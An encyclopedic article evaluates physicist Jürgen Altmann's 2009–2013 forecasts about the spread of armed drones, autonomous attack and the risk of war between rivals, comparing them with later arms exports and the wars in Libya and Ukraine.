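# Jürgen Altmann's forecasts of arms races in uninhabited military vehicles, 2009–2013

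## Altmann's studies and the armed drones of the time

Jürgen Altmann is a German physicist, born in 1949, who has worked on the technical problems of disarmament since 1985. Between 2009 and 2013 he published a series of warnings about armed military vehicles without crews, the best known of which are drones, or uninhabited aircraft. He expected more states to acquire these vehicles and machines to take over the choice of targets, and he thought this would make war between rival states more likely. He proposed that states agree on bans and limits early, while only a few of them had the weapons. His forecasts can now be checked against more than ten years of wars and arms exports, but this requires knowing what he meant by his terms and what armies owned when he wrote.

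### From treaty verification to armed vehicles

Altmann earned his doctorate in physics at Hamburg in 1980, according to the Toda Peace Institute's *Jürgen Altmann*. His first field was verification, which is how parties to a treaty check that the others are keeping it. The group he works in began in 1988 as the Bochum Verification Project and has been at Dortmund since 1999. TU Dortmund's *Physics and Disarmament* describes the group's automatic sensors, which pick up sound, ground vibration and magnetic signals. Students there have measured, for example, the tremors that tracked vehicles send through different kinds of soil. Altmann's concern with verification continued in his later proposals for limits, which often refer to what an inspector could count or weigh.

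Altmann also pursued a second line of work, studying what a new military technology could do, and what harm it might bring, before armed forces have it. According to the dates in TU Dortmund's *Projects and Theses*, he studied microsystems (sensors and machines with parts far smaller than a millimetre) from February 2000 to July 2001. His book on their military uses came out in 2001. He then did the same for nanotechnology, with a grant from the German Foundation for Peace Research. *Nanotechnology and preventive arms control* (Altmann 2005) was his report to the foundation, and a book followed in 2006.

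Asked in 2010 how he came to the subject, Altmann recalled in *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control* that his microsystems study had already raised the problem of small and very small military robots, and that his nanotechnology study widened it to vehicles of every size. He therefore considered insect-sized machines before larger drones such as the Predator, which helps explain why he worries so much in his later papers about weapons smaller than half a metre.

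Altmann's first study devoted wholly to uninhabited vehicles was a joint report by researchers at Dortmund, Hamburg and Giessen. It was one of three expert reports on the military use of unmanned systems commissioned by the Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag, the German parliament. The team delivered the final text in September 2008, but it was not published until 2013, as *Stand und Perspektiven der militärischen Nutzung von unbemannten Systemen* ("State and prospects of the military use of unmanned systems"; Altmann, Alwardt and colleagues, 2013). According to the preface, Altmann led chapter 1, on history, terms and trends, and chapter 2, on the state of research and development. Four colleagues led the chapter on law, arms control and military stability, with Altmann in support. The report's technical expectations can therefore be attributed to him more directly than its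 passages on war and peace.

In 2009 Altmann published "Preventive Arms Control for Uninhabited Military Vehicles", which TU Dortmund's *Publications* lists as a chapter in the collection *Ethics and Robotics*. The chapter assesses armed and unarmed vehicles against a fixed set of criteria and makes preliminary recommendations. The account of its argument below relies on Altmann's later summaries.

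The foundation also paid for a larger project on armed systems, which ran from April 2009 to September 2010. In the 2010 interview, Altmann said it had four goals: to list the armed systems that existed or were in development, to describe the properties such systems would probably have over the next twenty years, to assess them, and to look for limits and ways of verifying those limits. The twenty years end in 2029, so it is too early to judge part of what he expected. He also promised a monograph. *Armed uninhabited vehicles* (Altmann 2020), a 76-page report in the foundation's research series, appeared a decade later and follows much the same plan as the four goals.

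The interview also belongs on the list because it is his plainest account of why he took up the subject. An institute for religion and peace in Vienna published it in a volume on the ethics and law of unmanned systems.

Two publications from 2013 drew on the project. In September 2012, the month in which the German defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, first clearly supported arming drones, the foundation held an evening for parliamentarians in Berlin. Brzoska and Altmann (2013) developed their contributions to that evening into *Unbemannte bewaffnete Systeme* ("Unmanned armed systems"). The peace researcher Michael Brzoska wrote the introduction, and Altmann covered trends, dangers and possible limits. Altmann's article in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* is the most detailed of the series. In it he examined the existing treaties and export rules one by one to identify which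 already covered armed vehicles without crews and where there were gaps.

That article appeared in a special issue edited by Altmann, Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow. According to their editorial, *Armed military robots* (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2013), the four read one another's papers, found that they shared the same worries, and met in Sheffield in September 2009, one of them by electronic link. They founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and called on governments to start discussing limits on military robots. A year later the committee held a workshop in Berlin, where 21 participants signed a more detailed statement and the founders decided on the special issue. Altmann said in the 2010 interview that the goal was to prevent "an unconstrained global arms race" and that few governments had responded so far.

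By 2010 Altmann was a campaigner as well as an analyst, and in 2013 he was an editor of the issue that carried his article. These roles are a reason to look at how he reached his conclusions, though they do not make his analysis wrong.

### What counts as an uninhabited vehicle

Altmann wrote his definitions with treaties in mind, where vague categories make cheating easier. He defined a vehicle as any at least partly artificial object that can move on land, at sea, in the air or in space and can carry something. An uninhabited vehicle has no human operator on board. It is armed if it carries a weapon or is itself the weapon. An armed vehicle is autonomous if it can select targets and attack them with no human decision beyond a general authorisation. He preferred "uninhabited" to the Pentagon's "unmanned" because it is gender-neutral, and he avoided "robot" because it also covers factory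 arms and suggests human-shaped machines.

A drone can have considerable autonomy without choosing whom to kill. In the 2013 foundation paper, Altmann noted that drones of the time could already follow a planned route on their own, and that some could also take off and land without help. He called a system automatic if it runs through a programmed sequence and corrects only for small disturbances such as wind, and autonomous if it chooses its own sequence of actions to reach a goal. He was most concerned about the last step in autonomy, in which the machine decides on the target and the attack.

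Altmann's definition of an uninhabited vehicle is much broader than everyday usage. It includes cruise missiles, because they fly without a pilot and carry a warhead, as well as ballistic missiles, torpedoes and satellites. The US Defense Department started from nearly the same idea, a powered vehicle with no human operator, but listed all of these as exceptions. Altmann thought the list arbitrary. A cruise missile that can take a new target in flight differs little from an expendable drone launched from a rail, and some new underwater vehicles closely resemble torpedoes. A ballistic missile carries a payload just as a space launcher does, and people readily call the launcher a vehicle. He did accept leaving out unguided artillery shells, which cannot change course, and mines and unattended sensors, which do not move.

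Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and Russia had given up ground-launched cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Altmann expected that a country which built a nuclear-armed drone with such a range would probably argue that it was not a cruise missile. A broad definition of uninhabited vehicles rules out that argument. But it also brings thousands of old missiles and torpedoes under any limit on such vehicles, so Altmann had to propose exceptions for them.

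TAB's *Stand und Perspektiven der militärischen Nutzung unbemannter Systeme* (2012), a brief from the Bundestag's technology assessment office, covered only reusable vehicles. It therefore excluded drones that destroy themselves on their targets, which Altmann's definition counts as armed vehicles. His definition excludes fixed guns without a crew, like those South Korea had placed at its border with the North, because they cannot move. He conceded that some questions would remain, such as how much implanted hardware turns an animal into a vehicle.

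### How he assessed a new weapon

All these studies start from the difference between relations within a country and relations between countries. A government can license a dangerous technology, inspect the people who use it and punish those who break the rules. Altmann (2026) writes in *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control* that no authority can do this between countries. Each state therefore keeps armed forces in case another attacks. Its neighbours see those forces as a threat and arm in turn, which leaves every state less safe even though each sought only its own safety. Altmann takes this idea, known as the security dilemma, from a 1950 article by John Herz.

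Arms control is one way out of an arms race. Rivals limit their forces together, and verification gives each of them reason to believe that the others are complying. Altmann lists three goals for arms control: to avoid war, to limit the damage if war happens anyway, and to save money. These goals can conflict, because a weapon that is cheap or does less damage per strike might still make war more likely. In such cases, he puts avoiding war first.

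Preventive arms control applies the same idea earlier, to weapons that armed forces have not yet introduced. Precedents include the conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993), which forbid development as well as use, and a 1995 protocol that bans blinding lasers. Altmann writes, however, that such partial successes did not significantly slow the race for better weapons, either during the Cold War or after it. In 1972, for instance, the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their defences against ballistic missiles, but they did not prevent each other from putting several warheads on one missile.

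He uses four steps to decide whether a technology calls for limits of this kind. First, he uses physics and engineering to work out what properties the weapon will have and what it will do to a target. Second, he considers how militaries might use it, including in unusual ways, and the damage to bystanders. Third, he assesses the results against a standard set of criteria. Fourth, if the results are bad on even one criterion, he looks for possible limits and ways to verify them.

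The criteria fall into three groups, which TU Dortmund's *Preventive Arms Control for Small and Very Small Armed Aircraft and Missiles* sets out for a later project:

- Arms control and law: whether the weapon would undermine existing or planned treaties, conflict with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), or serve as a weapon of mass destruction.
- Stability: whether it would destabilise the military situation between potential adversaries, drive an arms race or spread to further countries and groups. By destabilisation Altmann means a growing pressure to attack first or to react fast.
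- People, environment and society: whether it would endanger health, the environment, political systems or infrastructure, in peacetime too.

His forecasts about the spread of armed drones and about war between rivals both belong to the stability group.

The procedure is orderly and makes Altmann's reasoning easy to follow. But it tends to lead to a search for limits, because a single bad answer is enough to start one and it is hard to think of a major weapon that would pass on every count. According to the Dortmund page for the later project, written before the work was done, the researchers expected to find strong dangers. The procedure has no separate step for military benefits, although Altmann did not ignore them. He granted in 2013 that a slow drone can watch a target for longer than a jet and strike more precisely, but replied that this holds only for a side with complete control of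 the air.

### The armed drones of 2009 to 2013

Israel used armed drones in the 1980s. The United States began using them in 2001, when it fitted missiles to the Predator, until then a reconnaissance aircraft, and it later added the larger Reaper. British Pugwash's *Armed robots and military nanotechnology* (2010) summarises a talk Altmann gave in London in May 2010. He described the United States as the dominant player and thought other states were likely to follow if it succeeded.

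In his 2013 article, Altmann wrote that four countries seemed to have armed drones in service: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and Iran. The foundation paper of the same year has a table of armed drones that were ready for use, which also lists four countries, but not the same ones. Altmann arranged the table by country of origin, so it omits the United Kingdom, which flew American aircraft. It includes China because at the end of 2012 a Chinese manufacturer had presented the Wing Loong, a drone closely resembling the Predator, as immediately available.

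| Country | Type | Wingspan (m) | Payload (kg) | Range (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | MQ-9 Reaper | 20 | 1,360 | 8,500 |
| United States | MQ-1B Predator | 17 | 340 | 6,500 |
| United States | MQ-1C Sky Warrior | 17 | 360 | 350 |
| Israel | Delilah | 1.2 | 30 | 250 |
| Israel | Sparrow-N | 2.4 | 8 | 120 |
| Israel | Harop | 3.0 | 23 | 150 |
| Israel | Harpy/Cutlass | 3.0 | 32 | 500 |
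| Israel | Heron TP Eitan | 26 | 1,000 | not given |
| Iran | Ababil-T | 3.3 | 45 | 150 |
| Iran | Karrar | 2.5 | 227 | 500 |
| China | Wing Loong | 14 | 200 | 4,000 |

The eleven types include drones that release missiles or bombs and return, such as the Reaper, and drones that dive into their targets and explode, such as the Harpy and the Harop. Altmann's count of four countries does not use his own broad definition, which would include every state with cruise missiles, among them Russia and France. The count is therefore a baseline only for drones in the ordinary sense, and a later count is comparable only if it leaves out the same systems.

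Unarmed drones were already common. Brzoska and Altmann cite US Government Accountability Office figures for 2012 showing that more than 75 countries owned drones, nearly all for reconnaissance, and more than 50 were making or developing them. Four years earlier, Altmann and colleagues had told the Bundestag that about 50 countries produced drones and 20 exported them. Knowledge of how to build uninhabited aircraft had therefore spread well beyond the few states that had armed them.

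Much less was happening on land and at sea. Armies used thousands of small ground robots, but mostly to examine and defuse bombs, and uninhabited boats were mainly motorboats five to twelve metres long. American budget plans for 2011 to 2015 allotted an average of 6.2 billion dollars a year to uninhabited aircraft, 1.0 billion to ground vehicles and 0.1 billion to vessels.

The larger armed drones of these years were slow, propeller-driven aircraft, which the United States flew over Afghanistan and Pakistan against opponents who could do almost nothing to stop them. Jet-powered successors were still demonstrators or development projects in the United States and Europe, and Russia and China had shown concepts. A human operator still chose the target and released the weapon, and the Pentagon stated in its 2011 plan for unmanned systems that this would remain so "for the foreseeable future".

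## The forecast that armed drones and autonomous attack would spread

Altmann and his co-authors attached a date or a condition to most of their expectations about the spread of armed drones and autonomous attack, so readers can check them one by one. Where they gave a number of years, the last column of the table counts those years from the year of writing.

| Forecast | Made in | Time or condition |
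|---|---|---|
| Without controls, armed drones spread much further, as unarmed ones were doing | 2008 | From about 2018 |
| Armed forces widely introduce jet-powered combat drones | 2008 | 2018–2028 |
| Vehicles of 0.2–2 m, costing €1,000–100,000, reach non-state groups | 2008 | No date |
| Reconnaissance remains the main task of drones | 2008 | No date |
| Civilian drones remain a niche | 2008 | Until the safety problems are solved |
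| Numerous countries have armed drones | 2013 | 2023–2033 |
| Armed ground robots follow armed drones | 2013 | Several to many years later |
| Sea drones are of secondary importance | 2013 | While they stay few and lightly armed |
| Machines cannot tell fighters from civilians, except in very simple situations | 2008 | Until at least 2028 |
| Machines do not match human judgement in war | 2010 | Until at least 2020–2030 |

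The 2008 study also has a long list of introduction dates, which Altmann and colleagues took from a chart in the Pentagon's 2007 plan: armed boats without crews in 2017–2022, ground robots fighting as a networked group in 2017–2027, and air combat in 2020–2025. They doubted that American forces would meet such dates. Their doubt was strongest, and proved justified, for land combat vehicles, a third of which Congress wanted to drive without crews from 2015.

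### More owners and new sellers

In his first forecast, Altmann reasoned that many countries already built uninhabited aircraft, that anyone who could build an aircraft with a crew could build one without, and that replacing a camera with a missile would pose no great technical problem. He expected American purchases to give other governments a motive to follow, and arms firms abroad to press them to do so for fear of losing a future market. Five years later, in his part of Brzoska and Altmann, he allowed more time and wrote that numerous countries would very probably have armed drones within ten to twenty years.

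Armed drones have spread, as Altmann forecast. According to CNTR Monitor's *Technical, Military, and Political Developments in the Field of Drones* (2024), published by a German cluster of arms-control researchers, three countries had used armed drones by 2014, ten by 2018 and twenty by 2023. More countries own them than have used them. The Turkish manufacturer Baykar lists export contracts with 36 countries for its TB2, a propeller-driven armed drone, and with 16 for the larger Akıncı. These are the company's own figures, and they count contracts rather than deliveries. Adding Turkey, China, Russia and the four countries Altmann counted in 2013, none of which is a known TB2 export customer, brings the number of countries that have armed drones or have ordered them to more than forty.

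The 2013 forecast therefore came true near the start of its window. The 2008 forecast is vaguer, but the rise in use after 2015 fits a delay of about ten years, although fewer countries have armed drones even now than the 75 or more that owned drones of any kind in 2012.

Altmann was less good at predicting who would sell armed drones. In 2013 he ranked countries by how many types of drone they made, and his list of eight did not include Turkey or Iran. He did notice a Chinese manufacturer that wanted to fill the gap left by the United States' reluctance to export.

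Δημητράτος (2026), in *ΗΠΑ και Ιράν ευθύνονται για το 86% των παγκόσμιων εξαγωγών στρατιωτικών drones*, reports export figures for 2022 to 2025 from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The United States delivered 7,592 military drones, 95 percent of them to Ukraine. Iran delivered 6,800, 99 percent of them to Russia and most of them Shahed-136s, which fly hundreds of kilometres and explode on their targets. Germany came third with 1,000, Poland fourth with 690 and Turkey fifth with 381. (The article gives 16,822 as the joint total of the United States and Iran, but their separate figures add up to 14,392. That is 86 percent of 16,822, so the larger number must be the world total.)

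Turkey's 381 drones, however, went to 28 countries. The ranking also looks different without one-way attack drones and similar loitering munitions, which make up 97 percent of SIPRI's total. That leaves roughly 500 reusable drones over four years. TB2s made up 58 percent of Turkey's orders, which would account for some 220 of these. Iran and the United States shipped the most drones, nearly all for use in one war, while Turkey did more to spread drones to new owners. War on the Rocks cites data from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, that put Turkey first among drone exporters, ahead of China, the United States, Iran and Israel.

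### Cheap drones, armed groups and mass production

Altmann and his colleagues forecast that armed groups would be able to assemble small armed vehicles or get them from a state, citing examples from the hobby market. In 2003 a five-kilogram model aircraft flew from Canada to Ireland, steering itself over the Atlantic. By 2008 a Canadian firm was selling a 28-gram autopilot for 5,500 dollars. They expected flight control to become much easier as more firms offered such parts.

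Armed groups have since obtained drones by both routes. The Islamic State dropped grenades from small drones on American forces in Iraq in the 2010s. Iran sent 9.1 percent of its arms exports in 2021–25 to the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen, according to SIPRI's *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (2026), and The Jerusalem Post reports that these were missiles and drones. Prices fell below the forecast range, with CNTR Monitor putting most commercial small drones at a few hundred to a few thousand euros. The expected order was slightly off. The 2008 team thought that armed groups would get aircraft first, then land and underwater vehicles, and perhaps surface boats, but the Houthis rammed a Saudi frigate with an explosive boat in 2017.

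The team did not foresee how the parts would become so cheap. They expected civilian drones to remain a niche until engineers had found a way to keep them from colliding with other aircraft and the public trusted it. But quadcopters that fly low and close to their owners mostly stay out of the way of airliners, and people bought them without waiting for a general solution. CNTR Monitor cites an estimate of 8.8 billion dollars for civilian sales in 2022. In 2008 the team had estimated the whole world market for uninhabited aircraft, military and civilian, at 3.0 billion euros. They did foresee that civilian technology would overtake military technology and be used in weapons, but they expected this to happen with ground vehicles.

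Altmann's later counts have the same blind spot. His group at Dortmund built a database of aircraft up to two metres in size. The project's first report, *Survey of the Status of Small Armed and Unarmed Uninhabited Aircraft*, covers 129 types from 27 countries. In *Preventive Arms Control*, Altmann, Pilch and colleagues (2021) gave the count for May 2021 as 152 types, still from 27 countries, of which 24 types from ten countries were armed. The survey excluded hobby aircraft, and *Databases of Small and Very Small UAVs and Missiles* (2022) also left out drones improvised by armed groups, to avoid helping anyone copy them. That precaution was reasonable, but the exclusions left mostly military designs in the database just before a war in which modified racing drones became a main weapon.

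FPV ("first person view") drones are small quadcopters that a pilot steers into the target through a camera. Russia and Ukraine used several tens of thousands of them in 2023, and Ukraine then aimed for a million in 2024. Ukrainian officials later said the country had produced about 2.2 million drones of all types in 2024, and the defence ministry planned to buy some 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. President Putin put Russian output in 2024 at more than 1.5 million. In July 2026 Russia's defence ministry announced that supply to the army had more than doubled compared with 2025, according to *military drones*, a news page of the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Governments at war have reasons to inflate such figures, but even half the reported output would far exceed the ceilings of thousands, maybe tens of thousands, that Altmann thought in 2013 states might want for small armed aircraft.

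### Reconnaissance and jets

Whether reconnaissance is still the main task of drones depends on what one counts as a drone. Armies use small drones heavily for observation, including to correct artillery fire, but the types that Russia and Ukraine use up in the largest numbers are built to attack. The 2008 team had made an exception for cruise missiles, and the Shahed works much like a cheap one, so it arguably does not count against the team's claim. FPV drones do count against it; according to unofficial Russian sources, six to ten of them were enough on average to destroy a Russian tank.

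The forecast period for jet-powered combat drones runs until 2028. Software for air combat, which the 2008 team had not expected drones to engage in for two decades, came early. In 2020 a computer program beat an elite American pilot 5–0 in a simulated dogfight, and in September 2023 the United States pitted a real jet under computer control against one flown by a human pilot. Fleets have been slower to develop. In the second half of 2025 the two American candidates for a jet-powered "wingman" drone were only making their first flights, and Turkey's Kızılelma fired its first air-to-air missile at a jet-powered target.

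### Ground robots and sea drones

The forecast for ground vehicles was cautious and has proved accurate. In December 2024, 23 years after the United States armed the Predator drone, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones, which it described as the first assault of its kind. Ukraine planned to supply its forces with about 15,000 ground robots in 2025, but most of them haul ammunition, lay mines or bring back the wounded. The obstacles that Altmann and his colleagues described in 2008, such as rough terrain, still explain much of why there are only a few thousand robots but millions of drones.

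He was most clearly wrong about what sea drones could do. In 2013 he described them as motorboats under 15 metres long, with light weapons and perhaps a small cannon, which could do little compared with a warship. He was right about their size, as Ukraine's Magura V5 is 5.5 metres long. But early in 2024 such boats sank a Russian missile corvette, a landing ship and a patrol ship within about five weeks, according to Ukraine's military intelligence. Russia had by then moved much of its Black Sea Fleet from Crimea to ports further east. In May 2025 the same agency announced that missiles fired from sea drones had shot down two Russian fighter jets.

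Altmann had judged the boats by the guns they could carry. Ukraine instead packed them with explosives and used the boats themselves as weapons, which his own definition of an armed vehicle covers. He had said his judgement would hold only while the boats stayed few and weak, and he thought underwater vehicles could change more. In December 2025 Ukraine's security service announced that an underwater drone had hit a Russian submarine in harbour at Novorossiysk. Russia denied any damage. The attacks all took place in an enclosed sea within reach of Ukraine's coast, so they are weak evidence of what such vehicles could do to fleets on the open ocean.

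### Arms race or wartime demand

Altmann forecast an arms race, in which rivals would respond to each other's drones with more drones and better defences. The record also fits a simpler explanation, that governments at war needed cheap weapons and could buy the parts on the civilian market.

The export figures favour wartime demand as an explanation. The two largest exporters supplied opposite sides of a single war, as Udinmwen (2026) also reports in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia*. American deliveries fell to 402 in 2025, while Iran delivered 2,002. Δημητράτος attributes the American drop to the Trump presidency, and nothing about Russia's drones explains it. Many of the countries that first used armed drones after 2015, including Nigeria, Iraq, Ethiopia, Mali and Burkina Faso, were fighting insurgents or a civil war, so they had reason to want drones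 even without a rival that had them.

Action and reaction are visible in the technology used in Ukraine, where jammers cut the link between pilot and drone, so engineers build drones that depend less on the link, which creates demand for defences that do not rely on jamming. The same pattern appears between great powers at peace. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, with about a billion dollars for 2024 and 2025, was to buy thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles for a possible war with China. China has been building a ship designed to carry drones and has flown its own dogfights between software and human pilots. Shephard's *The 2020s*, from a defence trade publisher, puts yearly drone spending at 2.9 billion dollars in 2020 and projects 16.3 billion for 2028, with Europe leading the rise. Fear of Russia is the obvious reason, though the spending total alone does not prove this.

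Altmann's arms-race mechanism explains what the large powers are buying and the speed of change at the front, but it explains the millions of FPV drones and most of the new owners of armed drones less well. Low prices and local wars would probably have spread armed drones even if the United States and China had held back.

### Five pressures towards autonomous attack

In 2013 Altmann gave five military reasons for letting a vehicle attack without waiting for its operator. He found all five, cautiously worded, in the Pentagon's plans.

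- Better sensors, image analysis and computers were making autonomous attack technically possible.
- To save money and staff, one soldier was to supervise several vehicles, which leaves no time to think about each shot.
- In a swarm that attacks several targets at once, people can only set the general aim.
- A vehicle that loses its radio link, perhaps because the enemy jams it, should keep fighting.
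- If two fleets of combat drones threaten each other, a few seconds of signal delay could mean that the enemy fires first.

In the 2010 interview, Altmann estimated that artificial intelligence would need at least one to two decades before it could assess a battlefield as well as a capable commander. He based this on the slow progress of robotics over fifty years and the scepticism of roboticists he trusted. He also mentioned RoboCup, a robot football competition whose organisers hoped to beat the human world champions by the middle of the century. He nevertheless expected autonomous attack much sooner, because armies would not wait for artificial intelligence to reach that level. If they introduced it within those one or two decades, he expected a marked rise in civilian deaths.

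A narrow form of autonomous attack already existed when Altmann made his forecast. Israel's Harpy, listed in his 2013 table of armed drones, circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives on the radar. The question was whether machines would also attack vehicles and people on their own.

### Libya and Ukraine

The most cited case is from Libya. In March 2021 the UN Security Council's panel of experts on the country reported that Tripoli government forces had pursued a retreating enemy a year earlier with drones and other weapons, including the Turkish Kargu-2, a small quadcopter with an explosive charge. The panel classed the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon, programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, and called this "fire, forget and find". But the panel did not identify any strike that a Kargu-2 had made in this mode, or anyone it had killed. The manufacturer's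 chief executive replied that the drone cannot attack until an operator presses the button. The case establishes only that someone took a weapon with this capability to war.

The evidence from Ukraine is much better, and it mostly documents target lock. The pilot flies an FPV drone towards the enemy and marks a vehicle on the screen. Software then follows the marked patch of the image and steers the drone into the vehicle over the last few hundred metres, even if the link to the pilot breaks. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. By Altmann's definition this is not autonomous attack, because a person has selected the target, although nobody can call the drone off once the link is gone.

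Other machines go further. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that uses a small onboard commercial computer to search for and select targets by itself. If this account from Russia's enemy is accurate, the V2U fully meets Altmann's definition. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian units had repeatedly used small groups of drones, typically three, that coordinate which one strikes and when after a person has approved the target.

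Jamming was the main driver of this shift toward automation. It defeats a drone that needs its pilot until the last second, whereas target lock lets the drone finish its attack without the pilot. CNTR Monitor likewise names resistance to jamming as the source of the pressure for more automation. Better sensors and computers made target lock affordable, but they enabled its adoption more than they motivated it. Swarms and the wish to save operators are starting to matter. Signal delay has played hardly any part, since FPV pilots sit a few kilometres from their targets and fleets of combat drones have not yet fought each other. Armies can also counter jamming without autonomy. Since 2024 both sides have flown drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which cannot be jammed and keeps the pilot in control until impact.

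### Recognising a tank and judging an attack

Machines can now recognise a tank, which is close to something Altmann and his colleagues allowed for in 2008. They excepted very simple situations from their twenty-year estimate, giving military vehicles at sea and in the air as a possible example, and a tank in an open field is not much harder to recognise.

The laws of war require an attacker to consider whether a vehicle's crew is surrendering, whether the people beside it are soldiers or civilians, and whether the military gain justifies the harm to them. Software that tracks a patch of pixels does none of this. With target lock, the pilot makes these judgements before marking the target, so they are only seconds old when the drone arrives. When a machine searches for its own targets, no person has made these judgements unless its commander has made sure beforehand that only legitimate targets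 are in the area.

Altmann's forecast about machine judgement extends to 2030 at the latest. The cases from Libya and Ukraine don't show whether it is right, because nobody in them compared a machine's decisions with a commander's. He based the forecast on fifty years of slow progress in robotics, which proved a poor guide to the next fifteen, as the dogfight of 2020 already suggested. His forecast that armies would not wait has held up better. Most countries still keep a person between a drone's sensors and the guns that fire on what it finds, for political reasons, but CNTR Monitor reported in 2024 that this restraint was becoming less common on the battlefields of Ukraine.

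## The forecast that armed drones would make war between rivals more likely

Altmann expected armed drones to become most dangerous once both sides in a rivalry had them. The United States had faced no such rival over Afghanistan and had no need to hurry. Between two well-armed states, he argued, similar aircraft could give an advantage to whichever side struck first and leave the other only seconds to react. He did not predict when this might happen. His forecast rests on four independent claims about how drones could lead to war, so some could be right even if others are wrong.

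### How drones could lead to war

One claim is that drones are suited to surprise attack because they can fly deep into another country undetected and without risking a pilot. In his part of Brzoska and Altmann, Altmann expected such attacks to extend to "decapitation" strikes, which aim to kill the enemy's leaders. A government that fears such a strike has a reason to attack first. Brzoska noted in the introduction that crewed aircraft could destroy everything a drone could, and he thought drones would only make certain targets easier to attack.

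Altmann also imagined two fleets of combat drones monitoring each other during a crisis, along a border or in international airspace. If people were too slow to respond, armed forces would program the drones to respond automatically. One side's drones might misclassify an unclear event as an attack and fire in response, and the other side's drones would fire back. Nobody could predict how the two systems would interact. Jamming would add to the confusion, and Altmann had warned in 2010 that the fog of war would be much thicker if both sides had drones.

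Altmann's gravest claim was that a nuclear state would be under pressure to launch early if it feared that swarms of small, conventionally armed drones could disable its missiles or command posts.

Finally, he thought drones would make governments more willing to use force. Democracies hesitate to go to war partly because their own soldiers may die, and drones remove much of that risk. He cited the American drone campaign in north-west Pakistan, because he found it hard to imagine Pakistan tolerating crewed American combat aircraft in its airspace. The example supports his claim that drones lower the threshold for using force, but the United States and Pakistan were not on the brink of war with each other.

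### The two fleets in numbers

Each fleet would have a strong reason to fire first if its opening volley could destroy most of the other. The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from Altmann. Suppose each side has 100 drones with one missile apiece and aims every missile at a different enemy drone. If each missile has a 0.8 chance of hitting, the first volley destroys 80 drones. The 20 survivors fire back and destroy 16. The side that fired first ends with 84 drones and its enemy with 20.

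If the hit chance is only 0.3, the first volley destroys 30 drones, and the surviving 70 then shoot down 21. This leaves the side that fired first with 79 drones and the other with 70. In general, the gap between the two sides is 100 times the square of the hit chance, so it shrinks quickly as the drones become harder to hit.

The side that fires first keeps about 80 drones in both cases, but the side that waits keeps 20 in one case and 70 in the other. A government would therefore strike first more from fear of being second than from hope of an easy victory. Altmann's argument holds for fleets that are close together, accurate and exposed. It weakens if the drones have decoys and jammers, or if most of the fleet is out of range. It also depends on a government caring enough about its drones to risk a war for them, which is less likely if they are cheap and easy to replace.

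Putting a person in charge is a limited safeguard. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“*, a written statement for the Bundestag, Altmann (2019) calculated that a supersonic missile covers five kilometres in about seven seconds. A supervisor who is unsure whether an attack is real would have to hold fire, and would lose the drones if the attack was real. Greater distance between the fleets would give the supervisor more time, though Altmann did not make that point in the statement.

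### From remote control to autonomous weapons

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (*Survival*, 2017), Altmann and Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, applied this reasoning to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. They distinguished arms race instability from crisis instability, in which each side gains by attacking quickly. Each kind can worsen the other. For example, Cold War competition produced missiles with several warheads, which increased the fear of a first strike.

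They mainly added evidence that interacting programs can run out of control. In 2011 the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. On 6 May 2010 high-speed trading programs played an essential part in a sudden crash on the New York Stock Exchange, which ended when automatic safeguards suspended trading. Rival armed forces have no common authority that could install such a safeguard, and they could not test their programs against each other beforehand.

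Altmann and Sauer compared this with the false alarms of the Cold War. Early-warning systems had mistaken sunlight on clouds, and a training tape loaded by accident, for nuclear attacks. People doubted and checked each alarm, and they had time to do so because a missile took ten to thirty minutes to arrive. With swarms at close range, there would be no time to check whether an apparent attack was only a glint of sun or a simple malfunction.

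They also expected armed drones to make deliberate attacks more tempting. Autonomous drones would reduce the risk to soldiers, could be cheap, and could overwhelm defences by coming from many directions at once. Larger "motherships" could carry small drones close to their targets. Even a swarm that could not destroy a nuclear arsenal might damage antennas or sensors, and that possibility alone would make nuclear rivals more nervous.

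The analogies show that fast programs can surprise their owners, but not how often armies would let such programs control weapons in a crisis. Altmann and Sauer themselves noted that a force that fears its machines will shoot at each other has an incentive to keep people in charge, but they argued that competition for speed would wear down this caution. They limited the argument to opponents who both have such weapons.

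### Attacks deep inside Russia and Iran

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones that its security service had smuggled into Russia on lorries. The lorries brought the drones within range of the bases, a role that Altmann and Sauer had described for motherships. President Zelensky said that Ukraine used 117 drones. The security service claimed hits on 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed around ten. The targets included bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, some of them thousands of kilometres from Ukraine.

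Russia responded with conventional weapons, launching more than 400 drones and over 40 missiles against Ukraine on the night of 5 June. Its defence ministry called the attack a response to "terrorist acts". Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allowed it to use nuclear weapons after attacks on military sites whose loss would hamper a nuclear response, but it did not do so.

The attack confirms that cheap conventional drones can destroy nuclear bombers, but it is a much weaker test of whether such attacks create pressure to launch early. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia did not have to fear that a nuclear strike would follow. Russia's missile silos and submarines were untouched. The two countries had also been at war for more than three years, and Zelensky said the operation had taken over eighteen months to prepare. A similar attack between two nuclear powers in peacetime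 would test that pressure far more severely.

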